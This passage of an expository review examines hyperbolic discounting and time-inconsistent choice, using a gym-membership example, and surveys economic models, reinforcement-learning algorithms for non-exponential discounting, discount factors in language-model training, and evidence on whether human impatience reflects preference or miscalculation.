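The resolute agent has to remember when it made its plan. If it had started inside the gym with a free membership, exercising would have been worth −1 from the start and it would have gone home. Skalse and Abate prove that in some environments a resolute policy has to depend on more than the current situation, whereas naive and sophisticated policies that depend only on the current situation always exist if the number of steps is limited. A language model playing a resolute saver would therefore need the history of the plan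 as well as today's offer.

A naive agent can lose much more than a membership fee. In an example by Lattimore and Hutter, an agent can stop and collect a reward at any time, and the reward grows from 1/2 to 2/3 to 3/4 and so on. The agent gives full weight to rewards at the current step and the next, and none to later ones. At every step it prefers to wait for the next, slightly larger reward, so it waits forever and gets nothing. An agent that discounts exponentially with γ = 0.9 would stop at the third step and collect 3/4.

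A sophisticated agent with the same two-step view does stop, but its preferences don't determine when. It does better to wait now if it expects to stop at the next step, and to stop now if it expects to wait then. One self-consistent policy collects 1/2 immediately, and another collects 2/3 a step later. A designer simulating such an agent would need a further rule for choosing between them.

### Why lowering γ does not help

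A natural response is to make the agent less patient by lowering γ. An exponential agent that has joined the gym values exercising at 30γ − 16. Before joining, it values the whole plan at

−1 + γ(30γ − 16)

The expression in brackets is the value of exercising after joining. If it is negative, the plan is worth less than −1 and the agent won't join. So no exponential agent joins in order to exercise and then stays at home, whatever its γ.

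| Discounting | Joining and exercising, judged at the start | Exercising, judged after joining | What the agent does |
|---|---|---|---|
| γ = 0.9 | 8.9 | 11 | Joins and exercises |
| γ = 0.56 | −0.55 | 0.8 | Goes home, but would exercise if membership were free |
| γ = 0.5 | −1.5 | −1 | Goes home, and would not exercise even if membership were free |
| 1/(1 + t) | 1 | −1 | Depends on whether it is resolute, naive or sophisticated |

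Skalse and Abate prove that with exponential discounting, resolute, naive and sophisticated agents always behave the same way. After n steps, a resolute agent keeps its original weights for the remaining rewards, γ^n, γ^(n+1) and so on, while a naive agent resets them to 1, γ, γ² and so on. The resolute agent's weights are the naive agent's multiplied by γ^n, so both rank the remaining plans in the same order. A sophisticated agent, working backwards from the last step, finds that its later choices will be the ones it wants now, so it also follows the best plan.

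Letting the discount factor γ change over time does produce changes of mind. In *Markov Decision Processes with Time-Varying Geometric Discounting*, Gan, Hennes and colleagues (2023) consider a choice between 100 at step 3 and 110 at step 4. An agent with γ = 0.95 values these at 85.7 and 89.6, so it plans to wait for the 110. If its γ falls to 0.75 one step later, it values them at 56.3 and 46.4 and prefers the 100.

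However, this agent has become impatient about distant rewards as well as near ones. At γ = 0.75, it would also choose 100 in fifty steps over 110 in fifty-one. Gan and colleagues mention people who prefer 20 dollars now to 50 in three weeks, but would wait the extra three weeks if both payments were three years later. Someone who gives both answers on the same day can't be applying the same discount factor to every step of delay, even if that factor changes from one day to the next.

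Another possibility is to let γ depend on what the agent has just done or seen. Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, worked out exactly which preferences a reward function and a variable γ of this kind can represent. The preferences must satisfy the four standard axioms of expected utility theory and one new condition. If the same experience e comes before two possible futures A and B, it may shrink the difference in their values but may not reverse it:

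u(e, then A) − u(e, then B) = γ(e)·[u(A) − u(B)]

where γ(e) is between 0 and 1. The gym example breaks this condition. Let e be joining, A exercising and getting the benefit, and B going home. If the agent scores any sequence of events by hyperbolic discounting from its first step, the left side is 1 − (−1) = 2. The right side is γ(e)·(−1 − 0), which cannot be positive.

Some theorists regard this kind of consistency as a requirement of good planning. Pitis (2019), in *Rethinking the Discount Factor in Reinforcement Learning*, adopts it as an axiom in a minimal account of rational planning. The axiom is reasonable for an agent that should plan well, but it rules out the behaviour that a simulated gym member needs to show.

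### Can a different reward function reproduce the behaviour?

So far the rewards in the gym example have stayed at −1, −16 and 30. A designer could instead keep exponential discounting and change the rewards. For one fixed situation, some reward function would then make the agent act like a person who joins the gym and doesn't go.

*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) describes a reward function that gives 1 for whatever action a person would take and 0 for any other. An agent that maximises its immediate reward will copy the person exactly. For an agent that looks further ahead, a reward of 0 for the person's action and −1 for any other is safer, because the agent can't gain by departing from the person's behaviour to prolong the task. In the gym example, the agent gets −1 for going home at the start and −1 for exercising.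 An exponential agent with any γ above zero will therefore join and go home, as the naive hyperbolic agent does.

The same method also works for choices that are partly random. Many models give each action a probability proportional to e raised to the power of its value. If someone takes 50 dollars today in 70% of cases and waits in 30%, a reward of ln 0.7 for taking the money and ln 0.3 for waiting reproduces that split in a single choice.

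But such a reward function only records what the person did. If the benefit of exercise rises from 30 to 40, the hyperbolic agent will value exercising after joining at −16 + 20 = 4, so it will exercise. The copied reward still penalises exercising, so the exponential agent will still go home. A choice with a new delay or a new option has no recorded action to reward. A designer would first have to find out what the person does in that case, which the simulation was supposed to predict.

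By comparison, a single hyperbolic k predicts a good deal about new choices, including how near a smaller reward must be before a person switches to it. That prediction could be wrong, whereas the copying trick can fit any behaviour, so its success in one situation is no evidence about the next.

Armstrong and Mindermann note that researchers often want a reward function because it is shorter than a full description of behaviour and carries over to new environments. A copied reward has neither advantage. *The syntax and semantics of goals* (Abel and Ho, 2026) argues that a reward number has no meaning until someone specifies the preferences it expresses. The copied rewards of 0 and −1 express only a preference for doing what the person did.

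In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) studied more generally what rewards can express when they depend only on the current situation and action. In their setup, a designer has a task in mind and must choose rewards that lead a learning agent to do it. The paper proves that some tasks have no suitable reward function, and gives an efficient algorithm that either finds a suitable function for a given task or reports that none exists.

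For example, Alice may want Bob to exercise on exactly one of two days, either one. If exercising only on Monday and only on Tuesday are both optimal, then exercising and resting must be equally good on each day, so exercising on both days or neither is optimal too. Alice can solve this by including in Tuesday's situation whether Bob exercised on Monday. Even without that, she could choose rewards that make exercising only on Monday optimal, so this limit doesn't prevent a reward function from copying one definite pattern of behaviour.

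Abel and colleagues showed that a task can have a suitable reward function in each of several environments without having one that works in all of them. Preference reversals raise a similar problem. People may choose 50 dollars today over 100 dollars later, but choose the 100 dollars when both payments are delayed by a year. A designer can easily find rewards for the two sums that make an exponential agent give either answer alone. But no rewards for the two sums and no γ produce both answers, because the extra year multiplies both values by γ^365, which doesn't change which is larger. Since the rewards can be any numbers, it doesn't help to suppose that people value 100 dollars at more or less than twice 50.

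A reward and a discount factor can still produce a change of mind if the reward depends on how the agent gets the money. Suppose γ is 0.999 per day, each dollar is worth 1, and taking cash on the spot adds a bonus of 45. The agent takes 50 dollars today over 100 dollars in 100 days, because 50 + 45 = 95 is more than the 90.5 that the later payment is worth. If it has to make a binding choice a year in advance, there is no bonus and it chooses the 100 dollars.

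This agent gives both of the answers that people give, but it hasn't changed its mind. If it could choose between deciding today and deciding in a year, it would wait, because deciding later would let it collect the bonus. Someone who expects to give in to temptation, and regards that as a mistake, would rather decide now.

### Paying to lose an option

This difference is easiest to see when agents can give something up to restrict their own choices. Economists use the term "commitment device" for an arrangement that penalizes or removes some of a person's later options. Strotz saw that people who know they won't stick to their plans may want such a device even if they have to give something up for it. His paper opens with Odysseus asking his crew to tie him to the mast.

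Suppose the gym offers a contract that forces members to exercise. The sophisticated agent values joining and exercising at 1, and without the contract it would go home, which is worth 0. It would therefore pay up to 1 for the contract on top of the membership fee. A penalty of slightly more than 1 for going home would work just as well, because exercising is worth −1 when the agent decides whether to do it. The agent would exercise and never have to pay the penalty.

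The resolute agent pays nothing for the contract because it will exercise anyway, and the naive agent pays nothing because it wrongly believes it will too. In a lecture, Laibson (2018) made the general point that naive agents prefer freedom, other things being equal.

An exponential discounter would not pay to remove its own future options. Removing options can never improve the best available plan, and the agent already expects to follow that plan. In an MIT lecture, the economist Frank Schilbach gave the example of a student who agrees to pay a friend 100 dollars if a problem set isn't finished by Friday at five. This agreement makes no sense for an exponential discounter, because the penalty can only cost it money.

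The exception is a reward function that favours commitment itself. Some economists model temptation as a loss people suffer when they resist an available option. Consider an exponential agent with γ = 0.9 that loses 2 whenever it exercises while free to go home. A binding contract removes that loss, so one step earlier the agent would give up as much as 0.9 × 2 = 1.8 in reward for the contract. Giving up reward for commitment is therefore not conclusive evidence of time-inconsistent preferences.

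An experimenter could distinguish the two explanations by offering a simulated agent a contract and later offering to cancel it. At the gym, the sophisticated hyperbolic agent would give up a reward of up to 1 to get out of the contract. The exponential agent assigns exercising a value of 11 and would keep the contract.

A simulated agent that often buys commitment might still not resemble people. In *Why Don't Present-Biased Agents Make Commitments?*, Laibson (2015) observes that people rarely buy it, and uses a model of procrastination to explore why. In the model, the costs of commitment often outweigh the benefits people expect from it. One reason is that people's circumstances change. A 10% chance of an injury that raises the cost of exercising from 16 to 36 adds 2 to the expected cost. Before joining, the agent weights this increase by one half, so the value of an unconditional contract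 falls from 1 to zero. A low demand for commitment is therefore weak evidence that people are time-consistent.

People may also foresee only part of their change of mind. Lecture slides from MIT OpenCourseWare describe such a person with two numbers, their actual present bias β and the weaker bias they expect to have later, β̂, which is between β and 1. Suppose a gym member has quasi-hyperbolic discounting with δ = 1, β = 0.5 and β̂ = 0.52. They expect exercising to be worth −16 + 0.52 × 30 = −0.4 once they are at the gym, so they sign up, thinking that a penalty of 0.5 for going home will be enough to make them exercise. When they get there, exercising is actually worth −16 + 0.5 × 30 = −1, so they go home and pay the penalty as well as the fee.

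This person would have been better off with no contract. In *When Commitment Fails*, John argues that real commitment contracts can harm people in the same way when they are overconfident about their behaviour. To reproduce the mistake, a simulated agent needs both a non-exponential discount function and an inaccurate forecast of its own choices.

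## Learning algorithms that discount the future as people do

Replacing γ^t with 1/(1 + kt) in an agent's return is easy and gives the agent a reason to join a gym and then stay at home. Training such an agent is harder because most reinforcement learning algorithms use a shortcut that works only with exponential discounting.

### The Bellman equation

The discounted return r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … equals r₀ + γ(r₁ + γr₂ + …). The part in brackets is the return as the agent will calculate it one step later. The value of an action is therefore the immediate reward plus γ times the value of what the agent does next:

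Q(s, a) = r + γQ(s′, a′)

Q(s, a) is the return the agent can expect if it takes action a in situation s, and s′ and a′ are the next situation and action. If chance affects what happens next, the right-hand side is an average over the possibilities. This equation, called the Bellman equation, lets an agent learn before it knows how things will end. After each step, the agent moves its estimate of Q(s, a) part of the way towards r + γQ(s′, a′). In Q-learning, a common version of this method, a′ is whichever action has the highest estimated value in s′.

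The equation fails with hyperbolic discounting. In the gym example, a member values exercising at −1, but the same effort and benefit add −8 + 10 = 2 to the value of joining. No discount factor turns −1 into 2, so an agent that stored only the −1 couldn't work out whether to join.

### Building a hyperbola from exponentials

Fedus, Gelada and colleagues (2019), in *Hyperbolic Discounting and Learning over Multiple Horizons*, found a way to keep the Bellman equation. It relies on an integral:

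∫₀¹ γ^(kt) dγ = [γ^(kt+1)/(kt + 1)]₀¹ = 1/(1 + kt)

The hyperbolic weight is the average of the exponential weights γ^(kt) over all γ between 0 and 1. For k = 1, the weight is 1/2 at t = 1, which is the average of γ, and 1/3 at t = 2, which is the average of γ². The average curve of a group of exponential discounters is hyperbolic for the same reason, but here a single agent uses all the discount factors.

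A value is a weighted sum of rewards, so averaging the weights also averages the values. If an agent's behavior is fixed, the hyperbolic value of an action is the average of its exponential values, each of which has its own Bellman equation.

In practice, the agent uses a limited set of discount factors. A single neural network estimates the value of every action separately for each factor, and Q-learning trains each set of estimates with its own γ. For each action, the agent then computes a weighted sum of the estimates, which approximates the integral, and it takes the action with the highest sum.

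Ten evenly spaced discount factors from 0.05 to 0.95, with k = 1, give almost exactly the right weight after two steps, but after 100 steps they give 0.0006 instead of 0.0099. Any finite set of factors eventually gives too little weight, because the largest factor dominates at long delays and the discounting becomes exponential. Fedus and colleagues therefore used more factors close to 1, but not too close, because factors very near 1 can make learning unstable.

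### Where the gains came from

Fedus and colleagues first tested the method in Pathworld, where an agent decides once which path to take. Path number i is i² steps long and gives a reward of i at the end. The design draws on a 1998 result by Peter Sozou. He showed that a reward's expected value falls hyperbolically with delay if the reward might disappear at a constant but unknown rate and the possible rates follow an exponential distribution.

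The researchers trained the agents without risk, then tested them with risks drawn from such a distribution. When k matched the true average risk, the hyperbolic agent estimated the value of the paths with a mean squared error of 0.002, compared with at least 0.566 for every agent with a single γ. An agent with γ = 0.975 chose the right path but misjudged the value of the others. It would value a reward of 10 after 100 steps at about 0.8, when the true value is 1.67.

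This advantage was fragile. With k at half its true value, the error rose to 0.814, worse than that of the best single γ. When the risks came from a uniform distribution, the hyperbolic agent's error was 0.235, compared with 0.266 for γ = 0.975. Pathworld also can't show whether an agent changes its mind, because the agent makes no decisions after the first step.

The researchers then added the method to Rainbow, a strong agent for Atari video games. The new agent, Hyper-Rainbow, beat Rainbow in 14 of 19 games. Unlike Rainbow, it learned values for many discount factors and acted on their hyperbolic combination. To separate the effects of these two changes, the researchers built Multi-Rainbow, which learned the same values but acted on only one of them. It did nearly as well as Hyper-Rainbow, so most or all of the gain came from learning values for many discount factors, and there was little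 evidence that hyperbolic discounting helped. A high score in a video game is also no evidence that an agent chooses as people do.

### What kind of agent does this produce?

The averaging argument requires the agent to behave in one fixed way, but Q-learning calculates each value function using the later actions that are best for its own γ. In the gym example, the value functions with a high γ are calculated as if the member will exercise, and those with a low γ as if the member will go home.

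The dividing line is γ = 8/15, where exercising is worth nothing to a member. Joining is worth −1 + γ(30γ − 16) for factors above it, and −1 for the rest. With k = 1, the average is

−1 + ∫ γ(30γ − 16) dγ ≈ 1.76, with γ running from 8/15 to 1

A hyperbolic discounter would value even the best plan at only 1. The agent joins, then finds that the average value of exercising is 15 − 16 = −1 and goes home, as a naive agent would.

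But the inflated value can also cause mistakes that a naive agent would avoid. If membership cost 2.5 instead of 1, joining and exercising would be worth −0.5 from the start, so resolute, naive and sophisticated agents would all go home. The combined value functions would put joining at about 0.26, so this agent would pay the fee and then go home without exercising. It is best described as a naive agent with some extra optimism that comes from the algorithm, not from anything known about people.

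Schultheis, Rothkopf and Koeppl (2022) object in *Reinforcement Learning with Non-Exponential Discounting* that the agent's policy does not depend on time, so the agent can't reverse its preferences. This is right if the agent's situation stays the same. But joining the gym changes the situation, and so does a payment getting closer, if the agent can see how many days are left.

### Adding a clock

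Schultheis and colleagues' own method works in continuous time with any discount function S, and the agent keeps track of the time. At time t, a reward at a later time τ has the weight S(τ)/S(t). Dividing by S(t) doesn't change the relative sizes of the weights, so the agent is resolute. A neural network estimates values from the situation and the time, and training reduces how much these estimates violate a continuous-time version of the Bellman equation. The designer must already have a model of how the environment works.

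In one simulation by Schultheis and colleagues, an agent could either spend its income or invest it. It spent at first and invested later. They call this a preference reversal, but it runs opposite to the one seen in people. A hyperbolic discount curve flattens out, so an agent that keeps its original weights becomes more patient over time.

If such an agent plans a year ahead to wait for 100 dollars rather than take 50 dollars sooner, it will still wait when the year is up. A person with the same plan may give in to temptation and take the 50.

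*Decoupling Time and Risk* (2026) reports that a time-dependent policy learned faster and earned higher returns than the method of Fedus and colleagues. That is a good reason to use a time-dependent policy when the aim is a high return, but a designer who wants to simulate people who abandon their plans may prefer a lower one.

### A game between present and future selves

Another approach is to let each later self choose for itself. *A Subgame Perfect Equilibrium Reinforcement Learning Approach to Time-inconsistent Problems* (Lesmana and Pun, 2021) treats the agent at each step as a separate player in a game. Each player chooses only the action at its own step and knows how the later players will act in every situation. A sophisticated agent follows a subgame perfect equilibrium, which is a policy where no player can do better by changing its own action while the later players keep to theirs.

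Their algorithm works backwards from the last step. It can't simply pass values back, because tomorrow's self weights the future differently from today's, so it adds a correction. The value of an action to today's self is today's reward, plus the value of what follows to tomorrow's self, minus the amount by which tomorrow's self values it more highly than today's self does. For joining the gym and exercising, this gives

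−1 + (−1) − (−1 − 2) = 1

which is the right answer. To calculate the corrections, the algorithm has to keep track of how each self would value every later reward, and this becomes expensive when there are many steps.

Lesmana and Pun prove that the method reaches an equilibrium if the problem has a fixed last step. They tested it on an investment problem in which the inconsistency came from the investor's dislike of variable returns, not from discounting, so the test does not show whether the method reproduces human impatience.

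Impatience can still do harm when an agent foresees it. *Value Maximization under Stochastic Quasi-Hyperbolic Discounting* (Yan, Wang and Zhu, 2024) studies a firm whose managers are present-biased and know it, and solves exactly the game they play with their future selves. The managers pay dividends sooner than exponential discounters would, which lowers the firm's value.

### Several equilibria, or none that an algorithm can find

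An agent cannot work backwards if there is no last step. Suppose it has a job that it can do on any day. The job gives a reward of −4 on the day the agent does it and 10 the day after. The agent discounts quasi-hyperbolically, with β = 0.5 and δ = 0.9, so doing the job today is worth −4 + 0.5 × 0.9 × 10 = 0.5. If the agent expects to do it tomorrow, waiting is worth 0.5 × (−0.9 × 4 + 0.81 × 10) = 2.25.

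An agent that ignores the date has only two deterministic policies, doing the job at once or never doing it. Neither is an equilibrium, because today's self would rather wait if it expected to do the job tomorrow, and would rather do the job now if it expected never to do it. In the only equilibrium, the agent does the job with a probability of 1/36 each day, which makes waiting worth 0.5, the same as doing the job now.

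An agent that can use a calendar could also set aside one day in every 16 for the job. On that day, waiting for the next such day is worth only 0.46, so it does the job. On any other day, waiting is worth at least 0.51, so it waits. The 16 possible starting days give 16 equilibria. Each self would like the next day's self to do the job, so no equilibrium is best for all of them. To simulate people, a designer would need evidence about which equilibrium people follow, if any.

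Random equilibria exist under much broader conditions. *Relaxed Equilibria for Time-Inconsistent Markov Decision Processes* (Bayraktar, Huang and colleagues, 2023) proves that they exist for a wide range of discount functions when the number of possible situations is finite. *Time-Inconsistent MDPs with Entropy Regularization* (Cao and Wang, 2026) extends the result to infinitely many situations and rewards of unlimited size.

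Cao and Wang also study an algorithm for finding an equilibrium. It alternates between calculating the values of actions under the current policy and shifting the policy towards actions with higher values, while keeping some randomness. If the agent discounts the future steeply enough, there is only one equilibrium and the algorithm approaches it exponentially fast.

With weaker discounting, the algorithm can fail even if there is only one equilibrium. In their example, an agent receives a penalty of 2 for every step it spends in a bad situation and an extra penalty of 4 for leaving permanently. Its discount function is the average of 0.99^t and 0.01^t. If its current policy is almost always to stay, its expected future penalties total about 51, so the algorithm changes the policy to leaving. If its policy is to leave at the next opportunity, its expected future penalties total about 3, less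 than the extra 4 for leaving now, so the algorithm changes the policy back to staying. The algorithm alternates between these two policies forever. In the equilibrium, the agent leaves about half the time.

The convergence result doesn't cover the hyperbola 1/(1 + kt), which is an average of exponentials with factors arbitrarily close to 1. Schultheis and colleagues also point out that, under this curve, a steady positive reward over an unlimited future would have infinite value. A designer must either end the simulation at some point or use a curve that falls faster. *Deterministic Policy Gradient for Learning Equilibrium in Time-Inconsistent Control Problems* (2026) describes progress on learning equilibria in continuous time as very limited.

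### The discount factor in language-model training

A language model needs none of these methods to answer a questionnaire. Whether it answers "50 dollars today" or "100 dollars in a year", it receives no money and doesn't have to wait. Either answer ends the task within a few words, so the training algorithm can reward the model immediately, for example for giving the same answer as a person.

The γ in training applies to the model's own steps. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026) describes each token as a step when a model writes a single response, and each turn as a step when it works through a longer task, such as using software. If the only reward comes at the end, γ determines how much credit the earlier tokens or turns receive for it.

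With γ = 0.99, the first token of a correct 20-token response gets 83% of the reward, while the first token of a correct 200-token response gets 14%. The delay in the question has no effect on these numbers. According to *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026), the standard setting for language models is γ = 1, and a lower value creates a preference for shorter outputs. (At most, a low γ would favour whichever answer has fewer words.)

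Experiments confirm that a low γ produces this kind of impatience. In *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning* (2025), models trained with γ below 1 gave shorter responses with about the same accuracy on average, though a very low γ could make them less accurate. *ProCredit* (2026) found that discounting did more harm in tasks with several turns, where raising γ from 0.95 to 1 improved task success by roughly 3 to 13 points, depending on the model. The lower γ hurt most on medium and hard tasks because it discouraged steps they required.

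A low γ could still affect a model's answers about money indirectly, by shortening its reasoning. Written reasoning makes some models more patient and others less, so this effect could go in either direction, and adjusting γ would be a poor way to control it.

### When the two kinds of discounting meet

The training discount can become the simulated person's patience in a long simulation where payoffs accumulate. Suppose a model plays a saver for many turns, with each turn representing a month, and receives a training reward each month equal to the benefit the saver gets from spending. *Empowering Multi-Turn Tool-Integrated Agentic Reasoning with Group Turn Policy Optimization* (2025) uses a formula for tool-using models that would suit this case. The return credited to turn j is

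R_j = r_j + γr_(j+1) + γ²r_(j+2) + …

If γ is 0.9 per month and benefits are proportional to dollars, the saver would choose 100 dollars in six months over 50 dollars now, because the later payment is worth about 53 dollars today. With a seven-month wait, the 100 dollars would be worth only about 48, so the saver would take the 50.

γ represents the saver's own discounting only if the training reward is the saver's payoff and arrives in the turn when the saver receives it. Each turn must also cover the same amount of time. If turns normally last a month but one skips a year, γ discounts that year as if it were a month. If the model is rewarded only at the end, for resembling a person, γ just divides credit for that reward among the turns.

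A designer could replace the powers of γ with hyperbolic weights, but would have to decide when to start counting the delay. If the count restarts at each turn, exercising gets a return of −1, so training discourages it. Once the agent learns to go home after joining, joining also gets a return of −1, and training discourages that too. If training converges, it produces a sophisticated agent.

If the count always starts from the first turn, exercising contributes 2 and the whole plan is worth 1. Training then encourages the agent to join and exercise, which makes it resolute. Neither version produces an agent that joins and then stays at home. Training would have to credit joining with the expected benefits of exercise, but an agent that stays at home never receives those benefits.

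## Whether human impatience is a preference or an error of calculation

An algorithm that weights rewards by 1/(1 + kt) treats impatience as a preference. But people could produce the same curve because they doubt that a late payment will arrive, have only a vague idea of what it will be worth to them, or get the arithmetic wrong. The curve can also come from averaging over people who all discount exponentially.

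These explanations can predict the same answers on a questionnaire but differ on what would change those answers. A government guarantee on pensions should make savers more patient if they are impatient because they distrust the pension fund, but not if they are impatient because they care less about later years. An economist who tests the guarantee on simulated savers will get the wrong result if their impatience has a different cause from that of real savers.

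### A true preference

Strotz and Laibson treated impatience as a preference. In their view, people know what a later reward is worth and when it will come, but still give it less weight. The most direct support comes from people's choices about work rather than money. In an experiment by Augenblick and colleagues, participants put off tedious tasks when the tasks became imminent, and distrust of a late payment can't explain that.

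On this account, the discount function belongs in the agent's objective, along with a rule that makes the agent resolute, naive or sophisticated. Full sophistication may be too demanding for a simulated person. Gan and colleagues prove that when the discount factor varies over time, computing even the first action of an agent that foresees its later choices is EXPTIME-hard, so no algorithm can do it efficiently in every case.

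### Doubt about the payment

In Peter Sozou's 1998 model, a person has no preference for early rewards but discounts hyperbolically because a promised payment has a constant but unknown daily risk λ of not being made. The discount parameter k is the average daily risk the person expects.

This person does not go back on a plan. Each day that the payment survives is evidence that λ is low, and after s days Bayes' rule lowers k to k/(1 + ks). If k = 0.013 and the choice is between 50 dollars in a year and 100 dollars in a year and 100 days, the person plans to wait for the 100. After a year, k has fallen to about 0.0023, so the 100 dollars are worth about 81.5 dollars, which is more than 50, and the person still waits.

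Halevy (2005), in *Diminishing Impatience*, proves more generally that people who update their beliefs by Bayes' rule stick to their plans, whatever the risks, as long as their underlying time preference is exponential. Their answers on a single day will look increasingly patient at longer delays if and only if the risk per day falls over time. The risk of a broken promise may well fall in this way, since a promise that has held for a year is likely to hold for another week. The risk of death, however, rises with age after childhood. Halevy replies that people don't know how frail they are, so surviving another year is good news about their health, which can outweigh the effect of ageing.

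Dasgupta and Maskin, in *Uncertainty and Hyperbolic Discounting*, argue that Sozou's model predicts people will become more determined to wait, which is the opposite of a preference reversal. This is right if the two payments can fail separately and the person sees that neither has, because that is more evidence of safety than the original plan allowed for. If a single event, such as the experimenter going bankrupt, would cancel both payments, the preference doesn't change. In either case, Sozou's model can't explain why people abandon a plan to wait.

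Their own explanation is uncertainty about when a reward will arrive. A blackbird can watch either a raspberry bush or a blackberry bush, and crows may strip both. Suppose the raspberries are worth 10 and should ripen on day 10, and the blackberries are worth 16 and should ripen on day 20. Each crop also has a 3% chance of ripening on any given day before then, and the crows come at a rate of 10% per day. At the start, the blackberries are worth 5.0 and the raspberries 4.5, so the bird watches the blackberries. If neither crop has ripened early by day 10, the raspberries are worth 10 and the blackberries only 7.7, so the bird should switch to the raspberries.

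The bird's change of mind is not time-inconsistent, because the bird has learned that the blackberries did not ripen early. Dasgupta and Maskin suggest that evolution turned such good decisions into urges, which then mislead animals and people when the timing is unusual. The urge then works like a preference, even though it arose from uncertainty.

Some evidence suggests that people discount delayed rewards partly because they doubt they will receive them. In *A hyperbolic decay of subjective probability of obtaining delayed rewards*, participants' estimates of their chance of receiving a reward fell hyperbolically with its delay, and those whose estimates fell faster also discounted more. The correlation doesn't show whether the doubt or the impatience came first, since someone who dislikes waiting may find it easy to think of reasons why the money won't come.

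### Averaging over people

Average discounting in a group can also look hyperbolic when each person discounts exponentially but at a different rate, for example when half of a population discounts money by a factor of 0.99 per month and the other half by 0.80.

| Delay in months | Weight for the patient half | Weight for the impatient half | Average weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.990 | 0.800 | 0.895 |
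| 12 | 0.886 | 0.069 | 0.478 |
| 24 | 0.786 | 0.005 | 0.395 |

The average weight falls by 10.5% in the first month, but by only about 1.6% per month between months 12 and 24. By then the impatient half gives so little weight to the money that the average mostly follows the patient half.

An agent built from the average curve would reverse its choice when both payments are delayed equally, though nobody in the population does. Offered 50 dollars now or 55 in a month, it values the 55 at 49.2 and takes the 50. If both payments move a year later, it prefers the 55. In the population, the patient half waits in both cases and the impatient half never does. The agent also fails to match the overall share of people who wait, which is half in both cases, because it always takes the 50 in the first case and always waits in the second. Giving each simulated person their own γ fixes both problems.

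Averaging can't explain why a single person answers differently when both dates move, as many of Ainslie and Haendel's participants did.

### A blurred view of the future

Gabaix and Laibson (2022), in *Myopia and Discounting*, study agents who are perfectly patient but can only imagine the future imprecisely. Gershman and Bhui (2020), in *Rationally inattentive intertemporal choice*, set out the model for a single reward. Before thinking about the reward, the agent believes that its value u is normally distributed around zero with variance σ_u². Imagining the reward gives a signal s, which equals u on average but has an error with variance σ_ε²t, so the error is larger for later rewards. Bayes' rule then gives the best estimate of u:

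û = s/(1 + kt), where k = σ_ε²/σ_u²

The agent discounts hyperbolically because it gives less weight to what it imagines at longer delays, which keeps its estimate closer to its initial guess of zero. With k = 0.013, the error variance equals the variance of the agent's initial beliefs at a delay of 77 days, so the agent estimates the reward's value at half of what it imagines.

This agent does change its mind. In the introduction to an earlier version, *Myopia and discounting (2017)*, Gabaix and Laibson explain that such agents behave like naive hyperbolic discounters and don't want to commit themselves. The agent can't foresee the change, because if it expected its estimate to rise tomorrow, it would already have raised it today. Gabaix and Laibson also predict that more intelligent people will discount less, because they forecast better.

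Gershman and Bhui add that people can imagine a reward more precisely with effort, and that larger rewards justify more effort. Under their assumptions, the best amount of effort gives k = 1/(cr), where r is the size of the reward and c measures how strongly effort responds to it. This produces the magnitude effect. If k is 0.013 for 100 dollars, it is 0.0013 for 1,000 dollars. With a 100-day delay, the smaller reward keeps 43.5% of its value and the larger one 88.5%.

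The theory also predicts that choices about larger rewards will be less random. Gershman and Bhui found both patterns in existing data from 1,284 people, and their model fitted clearly better than several versions of hyperbolic discounting. In data from another 1,382 people, those who had to justify their answers discounted less and varied less, especially for small rewards. The theory predicts this if justification makes people think harder, but justification might also make them choose whatever sounds sensible. In a new experiment with 221 people, a flexible hyperbola whose k and randomness both changed with the size of the reward fitted best, though other predictions of the theory held up.

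A related paper, *It will be worth it, in the end*, models people as having stable exponential preferences but considering only the part of the future they have mentally simulated. An agent based on this model would need a limited planning horizon rather than a different discount function.

### Hyperbolic answers without any delay

If people seem impatient because they miscalculate, they should make the same errors when there is nothing to wait for. Enke, Graeber and Oprea (2024), in *Complexity and Time*, tested this with 500 participants. Some questions asked people to value a delayed payment, such as 50 dollars in 12 months. Others, called atemporal mirrors, asked them to value 50 dollars "shrunk" 12 times by 4% each time, with any bonus paid immediately. The right answer to this mirror question is 50 × 0.96^12, or about 30.60 dollars, however impatient someone is.

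People valued payments too low after a few shrinking steps and too high after many, so they appeared very impatient over short periods and more patient over long ones. The yearly discount rate implied by their answers fell by 5.6 percentage points for each extra year of delay and by 4.8 points, 86% as much, for each extra 12 shrinking steps. Answers to the two kinds of question had a correlation of 0.34. Fitting a quasi-hyperbolic model to the answers about shrinking payments gave β = 0.85, which would normally count as strong present bias.

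A simple rule shows how such an error could arise. Suppose someone's true discount factor is 0.96 per month, but they find the sum hard and give the correct weight only 70% of the say, with the rest going to a default guess of one half:

weight = 0.7 × 0.96^t + 0.3 × 0.5

This gives a reward one month away a weight of 0.82 instead of 0.96, and a reward 84 months away a weight of 0.17 instead of 0.03. The implied yearly discount rate falls from about 90% to 22% as the delay grows, although the person's preference is exponential.

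Two more sets of experiments by Enke and colleagues support this explanation. In the first, 645 people said how sure they were about each valuation and answered some questions twice. Where people were certain and consistent, the fall in impatience was only 10% as strong as in the other answers. In the second, the researchers wrote amounts or dates as sums, so that 40 dollars became (4*8/2)+(8*9/2)−12. Participants became less certain and less consistent, and their answers became more hyperbolic. They also had only 25 seconds to answer, so some of the effect may come from time pressure.

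When both payments moved further away, people became slightly more patient, by about 4 percentage points a year in the main experiment. Complexity did not explain this, because adding shrinking steps to both options had the opposite effect. This makes sense if people mainly misjudge the length of the gap between the two payments, which stays the same. A k fitted to choices between "now" and "later" may therefore predict far more preference reversals than people show. The reversals that do occur need another explanation, possibly a true present bias.

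### Are these answers mistakes?

Critics have questioned this method mainly when it is applied to gambles. In an earlier study, Oprea compared gambles such as a 10% chance of $25 with riskless versions such as 10% of $25 for sure, and found similar departures from expected value in both. Banki, Simonsohn and colleagues (2025), in *Decisions under risk are decisions under complexity comment*, attributed the similarity to the 75% of participants who had made errors on comprehension questions. Oprea (2025), in *Initial Reply to Banki, Simonsohn, Walatka and Wu (2025)*, answered that even among the other 25%, the similarity disappears in the median but remains in the mean.

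*When Are Decisions Improvable?* (Bernheim, Lucia and colleagues, 2026) reports new experiments on gambles, with more than 4,000 participants. The similarity was much weaker when participants understood that the riskless questions involved no risk. People also often reported low confidence because they couldn't know whether a gamble would pay off, which doesn't mean they decided badly.

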